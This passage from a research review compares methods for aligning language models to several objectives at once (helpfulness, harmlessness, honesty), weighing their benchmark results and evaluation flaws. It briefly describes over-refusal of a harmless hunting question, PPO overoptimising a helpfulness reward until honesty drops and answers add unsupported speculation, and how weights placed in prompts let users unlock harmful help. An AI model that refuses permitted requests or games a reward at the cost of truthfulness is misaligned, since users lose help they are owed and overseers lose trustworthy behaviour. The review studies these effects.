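Serving many weightings requires knowing how responses compare on every objective, and labelling each pair for five objectives costs five times as much as labelling it for one. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* reduces this cost by choosing which pairs to label and for which objective. Its method, OGC-DPO, uses a small model for each objective to predict a labeller's choice. It then selects pairs where this prediction differs most from the current model's preference,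 and where the resulting update would be unlike earlier ones for that objective.

For example, suppose the current model prefers response A with 70% probability. If a labeller would probably choose A 75% of the time when judging helpfulness and 10% of the time when judging harmlessness, the model would learn almost nothing from the helpfulness label, so the method would collect the harmlessness label.

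Each experiment had six rounds. In each round, reward models, rather than people, labelled 300 pairs chosen from 3,000 response pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model reached an average reward of 10.7 with OGC-DPO and 9.4 with randomly chosen pairs. Two existing selection methods that don't distinguish between objectives did worse than random choice. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, where average rewards were around 70 to 80, OGC-DPO led the best competing method by less than 0.3 points.

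About half of the pairs that OGC-DPO chose on PKU-SafeRLHF were conflict pairs. Excluding such pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The model's ranking of a conflict pair can't match both objectives' labels, so at least one label must be informative. These results support keeping conflict pairs when labels are scarce, although the experiments trained models only for equal weights.

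### Who sets the weights

The developer usually chooses the weights. *One Model for All* (2026) notes that standard training commits a model to a single average preference of the developer's choosing. Rame and colleagues object that engineers must then settle the trade-off before anyone can see its consequences, and argue that choosing among trained models is more transparent. Ren and colleagues describe a similar need for flexibility at Amazon, where priorities for product search vary between categories and each change in the weights normally means retraining. Some products also let users influence the trade-off. Xie and colleagues mention Bing Copilot, which offered modes for more accurate, more balanced or more creative answers.

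Letting users change the weight on length carries little risk, because the person who asks for short answers also reads them and can ask for more detail. Letting users lower the weight on safety is riskier, because that weight often protects other people, and the users most eager to lower it include those it is meant to stop. Even a well-meaning user may not notice the effect, because a dangerous error in medical advice can look just like a helpful answer.

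If a method puts the weights in the prompt and its training includes weightings with no weight on harmlessness, the model learns to help with any request under those weightings, and anyone who can edit the weights can bring out that behaviour. Soups carry a similar risk if the developer releases the original models, since one of them was trained for helpfulness alone.

A developer could fix safety's weight and let users divide the rest between objectives such as length and humour. Leaving low safety weights out of training would also do less to train the model to ignore harm. But setting a minimum weight for safety doesn't cap the level of harm, as the section on constraints explains, and Gupta and colleagues warn that putting weights in a prompt guides a model's responses without guaranteeing them. A firm limit on harm needs a constraint in training or a separate check on the responses.

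Raising the weight on safety is less dangerous, but it can lead to over-refusal. Lee and colleagues asked a MAESTRO model which animals one can hunt for fun. The model listed some and advised checking local laws and getting a licence when the weights were equal, but it refused to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

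## Comparisons between methods and how far they can be trusted

Almost every paper that proposes a way to balance objectives finds that its own method does best. The rankings of the other methods are more informative, especially where two studies tested the same method and got opposite results. MODPO is the easiest method to follow across studies because many papers include it as a competitor.

### One model with several output heads

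A language model's last layer, its output head, turns the network's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one model a separate head for each objective. The heads share the rest of the network, called the backbone. Their method, multi-action-head DPO (MAH-DPO), has four steps:

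1. Copy the fine-tuned model's head once per objective and add small random changes to each copy.
2. Compute an ordinary DPO loss on each objective's pairs, using only that objective's head.
3. Add up the losses with equal weights. Each head learns from one loss, while the backbone learns from all of them.
4. To generate text, use one head or take a weighted average of the heads' token scores.

Averaging the scores combines the heads the way MOD combines separate models, but MAH-DPO runs the backbone only once. With two heads, response time rose by 13% and memory use by 7%.

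Shen and colleagues used three tasks and averaged the results over three runs. In mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to solve competition problems correctly and explain the solutions engagingly. In tutoring, the same model taught Python, and reward models scored a simulated student's next reply for accuracy and engagement. The third task used UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

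| Method | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: engaging | Tutoring: accurate | Tutoring: engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 50.1% | 65.6% | 32.2% |
| DPO on all pairs pooled | 72.5% | 71.6% | 70.4% | 44.6% |
| MODPO | 72.8% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 36.0% |
| MAH-DPO, heads averaged | 72.5% | 87.3% | 68.9% | 45.1% |

MAH-DPO was far ahead on engaging mathematics, but in tutoring it did no better overall than ordinary DPO on the pooled pairs.

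MAH-DPO's heads barely specialised. The accuracy head never trained on an engagement pair, yet 86.7% of its solutions were engaging, compared with 88.4% for the engagement head. Most of the gain must therefore have come through the shared backbone. Moving all the weight from one head to the other changed accuracy by 0.9 points and engagement by 1.7, not much more than the variation between runs. The weights gave users little control on this task, and specialisation can't explain why MAH-DPO beat pooled DPO by 16 points.

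None of the training methods improved mathematical accuracy much, but searching during generation improved it more. At each step of a solution, the model proposed five continuations, and a reward model that scores partial solutions picked one. This raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. Adding the search to MAH-DPO gave 80.0% accuracy and 85.5% engagement, so here it worked better to train for one objective and search for the other.

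Shen and colleagues also trained models on 7,500 UltraFeedback pairs on which helpfulness and honesty disagree. Under pooled DPO, helpfulness fell from 0.580 to 0.340 and honesty from 0.304 to 0.073. This suggests that probability moved to responses outside the pairs, which the DPO loss doesn't constrain. If the contradictory labels had only cancelled out, the scores would have stayed near their starting values. MODPO, merged DPO models and MAH-DPO all avoided the collapse, and their scores were within 0.015 of each other on both objectives, so MAH-DPO's separate heads had no clear advantage over the older methods on real conflicts.

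### Why PPO lost honesty and truthfulness

On the UltraFeedback task, Shen and colleagues also tested PPO with an equally weighted sum of the three rewards. The last column of the table is the sum of the three scores.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
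| Merged DPO models | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 1.15 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| MAH-DPO, heads averaged | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO produced the most helpful model, but its honesty and truthfulness fell below the starting model's. MODPO improved helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Shen and colleagues suggest that keeping the objectives separate balances them better than optimising one summed reward with PPO.

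Summing the rewards can't be the whole explanation, because MODPO's derivation also starts from a weighted sum. The sum of scores for PPO's model isn't high either, and the model would be better than MODPO's only if helpfulness had more than about 55% of the weight. If PPO was maximising the sum of these scores, it reached a much lower sum than other methods did from the same starting point.

One possible cause is the scale of the rewards. Shen and colleagues normalised them before adding them together, but if helpfulness still varied more than the other rewards, it would have dominated training, as readability did in the translation experiment.

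Overoptimisation may also explain the falls in honesty and truthfulness. Across the test set, helpfulness correlated at 0.72 with honesty and 0.49 with truthfulness. If these correlations also hold among the answers to a single prompt, the covariance rule predicts that all three scores rise at first. Honesty and truthfulness would then have fallen only once PPO had found answers that the helpfulness model rated highly and the other two did not. One of Shen and colleagues' sample answers fits this pattern. When asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head of the MAH-DPO model added speculation about the player's future that the source text didn't support.

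PPO can work well with several objectives. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) rebalances the objectives' gradients during PPO-type training. Its model outperformed Safe RLHF and was competitive with models trained for helpfulness or safety alone. In Zhou and colleagues' original experiments, multi-objective RLHF came close to MODPO when scored by reward models. Shen and colleagues tested PPO at only one weighting, so their result is weak evidence against PPO in general. Repeating the experiment with several weightings and KL penalties, and tracking all three rewards during training, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

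### Where later studies rank MODPO

MODPO came second on the UltraFeedback task. Elsewhere its rank ranges from near the top to no better than the starting model.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on two datasets, using Llama 3 and Mistral models trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness, one after another. MODPO's average score ranked sixth or seventh in all four comparisons, though always ahead of plain DPO and simple parameter averaging. When the models were trained for harmlessness and helpfulness together, MODPO came second of seven on helpfulness, at 75.0%, and fourth on harmlessness, at 69.4%. The three methods with higher harmlessness all generate and score new responses, while MODPO learns from fixed pairs, so its low rank may be due more to the data than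 to the loss. Huang and colleagues also gave MODPO equal weights throughout, so their results don't show how it performs at other weightings.

A comparison from November 2026, in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, is even less favourable to MODPO. After MODPO training, the scores of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.47 to 0.44 for harmlessness and from 0.57 to 0.55 for honesty, and stayed at 0.59 for helpfulness. But the paper's own method adjusts the model's internal activations without training, and to make the comparison fair, the paper limited MODPO to "one-step parameter adaptation". If that means a single update, MODPO had barely begun to change the model.

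Some papers that seem to compare their method with MODPO compare it with something else. Chen and colleagues compared RACO with two methods, AMoPO and loss weighting. They call loss weighting "a MODPO baseline", but neither method uses MODPO's margin.

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied MODPO more systematically. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other criteria and trained models at five or six weightings per pair, using data from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. They trained models both to increase and to reduce verbosity, so the seven criteria give eight rows of results.

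| Second objective | Dataset | Conflict pairs | Weightings that improved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 3% | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 7% | All |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 20% | Two |
| Longer answers | HelpSteer | 23% | One |
| Shorter answers | HelpSteer | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 16% | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 19% | None |

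On HelpSteer, the share of conflict pairs predicted the results well. Correctness and helpfulness rarely conflict, and MODPO improved both at every weighting. When the second objective was shorter answers, MODPO could improve one objective only by worsening the other.

The UltraFeedback results contradict both this pattern and Shen and colleagues' finding that MODPO improves honesty and truthfulness on the same dataset. Every model that Tsoi and Dönmez trained on UltraFeedback scored below its starting model on the second objective, probably because the models always chose the most likely next token, which can make a model keep repeating itself. The answers grew to as many as 970 words, and over 95% of them repeated some four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez penalised repetition, the same models' answers became 59% shorter on average and their scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to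 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed.

Tsoi and Dönmez can't tell whether the answers became better or the reward model just gives repetitive answers lower scores. Either way, a setting unrelated to the training method determined whether MODPO seemed to work. The gains on correctness were also weaker and less consistent when training examples were limited to 512 tokens instead of 2,048.

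### Is there a ceiling on safety and helpfulness?

In the same May 2026 study, Huang and colleagues argue that safety and helpfulness conflict because most training prompts ask for only one thing. A purely harmful request leaves little room for a helpful answer, so a model trained on such requests learns to refuse. They call the result a ceiling and claim that sampling more responses to the same prompts can't raise it.

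A model wrote 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. On harmful prompts, over 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, however many the model wrote. This is weak evidence for a ceiling, because drawing more samples from an unchanged model isn't expected to change the share that gets each score. More samples could improve the best response in each group, which is the one used for training. The more relevant result is that DPO on pairs chosen from 16 responses gave 99.5% harmlessness and 54.4% helpfulness, while choosing from 64 gave 99.4% and 54.3%.

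Their method, MORA (multi-objective reward assimilation), changes the prompts instead:

1. Find harmful prompts on which the model's answers have low average helpfulness.
2. Have a language model merge each one with an unrelated harmless request, in four different versions.
3. Generate eight responses to each version. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels them safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores their quality.
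4. Discard versions whose responses are all safe or all unsafe. Of the rest, keep the one with the largest quality gap between the best safe response and the worst unsafe one.
5. Train with DPO, using those two responses as the preferred and rejected ones.

In one merged prompt, a user complains about a parked car, asks how to get it towed illegally, and then asks about a technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The ideal answer refuses the first request and answers the second. Refusing both is safe but scores poorly, so the model learns from the pairs to handle the two requests separately.

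The method produced 5,856 pairs, which replaced the ordinary safety data. The table shows the results of training for both objectives together.

| Method | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Plain DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| DPO on the best and worst of several new responses | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

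These are strong results, but the comparison leaves out Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), Xu and colleagues' method for conflict pairs. Both studies mixed PKU-SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback, and their scores for the starting model, plain DPO and MODPO are identical to one decimal place, so the results are probably comparable. RCS reached 96.3% on harmlessness and 77.0% on helpfulness with the original prompts. Rewriting the prompts therefore seems to have added only 0.2 points on harmlessness and 2.1 on helpfulness, and prompts with a single request don't impose the ceiling that Huang and colleagues describe.

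Whether safety and helpfulness inherently conflict depends partly on what counts as helpful. When Huang and colleagues analysed the sampled responses, they told the judge model to ignore ethics when scoring helpfulness. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb then scores low and clear instructions score high, so no training method can score well on both safety and helpfulness for that prompt. OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a standard under which a well-explained refusal can also count as helpful, so a response can more easily score well on both.

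The final tests don't contain this conflict, because Huang and colleagues measured harmlessness on AdvBench's harmful requests and helpfulness on AlpacaEval's general instructions. A model could get full marks on both by refusing the harmful requests and answering the rest well. Any trade-off between the two scores arises because training on one kind of prompt affects behaviour on another, and better training data can remove it. An inherent trade-off is more likely on dual-use questions, where the same details help both honest and malicious users.

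MORA didn't remove the effect of training order either. Training for harmlessness first gave 73.2% helpfulness, while training for helpfulness first gave 64.4%. Huang and colleagues call the method robust to the order, but the gap of 8.8 points is larger than most differences between methods in this field.

### Hypervolume, a score for a whole front

Hypervolume, the measure used in the COS-DPO and MI-EPO results, reduces a Pareto front to one number. *UniARM* (2026) defines it as the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the results, counting overlaps once.

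Model P from the first section is 80% helpful and 60% harmless, and model Q is 65% helpful and 85% harmless. With the reference point at 50% on both scores, P covers a rectangle of 30 × 10 = 300, and Q covers one of 15 × 35 = 525. The rectangles share 15 × 10 = 150, so the combined hypervolume of P and Q is 300 + 525 − 150 = 675. If another method produces a single model, S, that is 76% helpful and 77% harmless, S scores higher than the pair, with 26 × 27 = 702. But if the reference point is at zero, S scores lower, with 5,852 against 6,425.

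| Reference point | P and Q | S |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on both scores | 675 | 702 |
| 0% on both scores | 6,425 | 5,852 |

A more distant reference point gives more credit to models that are very good at one objective. *HEMO* (2026), a paper on multi-objective optimisation, normalises the scores and uses the same reference point for every method. This is necessary for a fair comparison, but which method wins can still depend on the point chosen.

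Adding another model to a front never reduces its hypervolume. A method tested at 11 weightings therefore has an advantage over one tested at five, and so does a method whose developers picked the best of many checkpoints.

*GraphAllocBench* warns that raw hypervolumes aren't comparable when the number of objectives differs, and percentage gains have a similar problem. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, MI-EPO's hypervolume on Qwen3-8B was 18% higher than MO-ODPO's with two objectives and 87% higher with three. If the gain were spread evenly across objectives, MI-EPO's scores would be about 9% further from the reference point on each objective in the first case and about 23% in the second. Its advantage did grow, but by much less than the hypervolumes suggest.

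Because fronts for language models usually plot average scores, a large hypervolume can also hide dangerous individual answers.

Some papers also report the mean inner product, which is the weighted sum of a model's rewards, averaged over all weightings. It is meant to show how closely a model follows the user's weights, but it also depends on overall quality. For example, a model that earns a reward of 1 on both of two objectives, whatever the weights, has a mean inner product of 1. A model that follows the weights exactly, earning (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) at three weightings, has inner products of 1, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of only 0.83.

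### Judges, sample sizes and test prompts

The measured improvement can be several times larger with one judge than with another. Here are three assessments of how often solutions in Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiment were engaging.

| Judge | Starting model | MAH-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 100 problems | 46% | 85% | 39 points |
| Majority of three people, 100 problems | 64% | 87% | 23 points |
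| GPT-4o, 500 problems | 84.2% | 96.8% | 12.6 points |

The Qwen model had also labelled the training pairs, so MAH-DPO learned to satisfy that judge. The other judges also found that the solutions became more engaging, but by a smaller amount. GPT-4o had little room to record a large gain, because it already rated most of the starting model's solutions as engaging. The human judges also disagreed with each other, rating between 39% and 80% of the starting model's solutions as engaging.

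Similar overlaps between training and testing are common. Llama Guard both selected MORA's training pairs and judged its harmlessness. The reward model that Tsoi and Dönmez used for scoring was trained on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. In the psychotherapy study, GPT-5 was used in both training and testing.

An average over objectives can also hide declines in some of them. In the HelpSteer experiments of *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, the competing pair-selection methods mainly improved complexity and verbosity, while helpfulness or correctness fell. Most users would probably consider those models worse.

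Tests that only measure how well models rank existing responses would miss problems in generated text, such as the repetition in the answers from Tsoi and Dönmez's study. The Pareto fronts for COS-DPO and Chen and colleagues' first comparison of RACO both have this limitation.

Many of the differences between methods are also too small to trust. In a test with 200 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model once. Shen and colleagues did three runs, which is better than most, and found that MODPO, merged DPO models and MAH-DPO had indistinguishable accuracies in mathematics. The same caution applies to the small leads of MGDA-Decoupled over equal weights and to the conflicting figures for plain DPO in CoDPO's experiments.

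Most of the models have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* used models with 1.3 billion for an early version of MOPO. Larger models may behave differently. AMoPO's adaptive weights, for example, seemed to help only the largest model.

The test prompts are often easy. A model can score close to 100% on AdvBench just by recognising obviously harmful requests. A more demanding evaluation would add disguised requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and topics and languages missing from the training data. MORA's merged prompts resemble one kind of disguise, in which a user slips a harmful request into an ordinary conversation. In one sample, the starting model balanced a chemical equation and then began to explain how to make a bomb, while the MORA model explained the equation and refused the harmful part. But because the MORA model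 was trained on prompts of this kind, the example doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise.

### Use in released models

In the two 2025 reports discussed earlier, neither developer put several objectives into one DPO loss. For Command A, Cohere handled refusals and helpfulness mainly in separate training stages, so it didn't have to choose weights for a combined loss. For GPT-5, OpenAI combined the objectives in one reward but optimised it with reinforcement learning.

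A developer who prefers DPO can get some of the benefits of reinforcement learning by generating and scoring new responses between rounds of training, but this gives up some of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.
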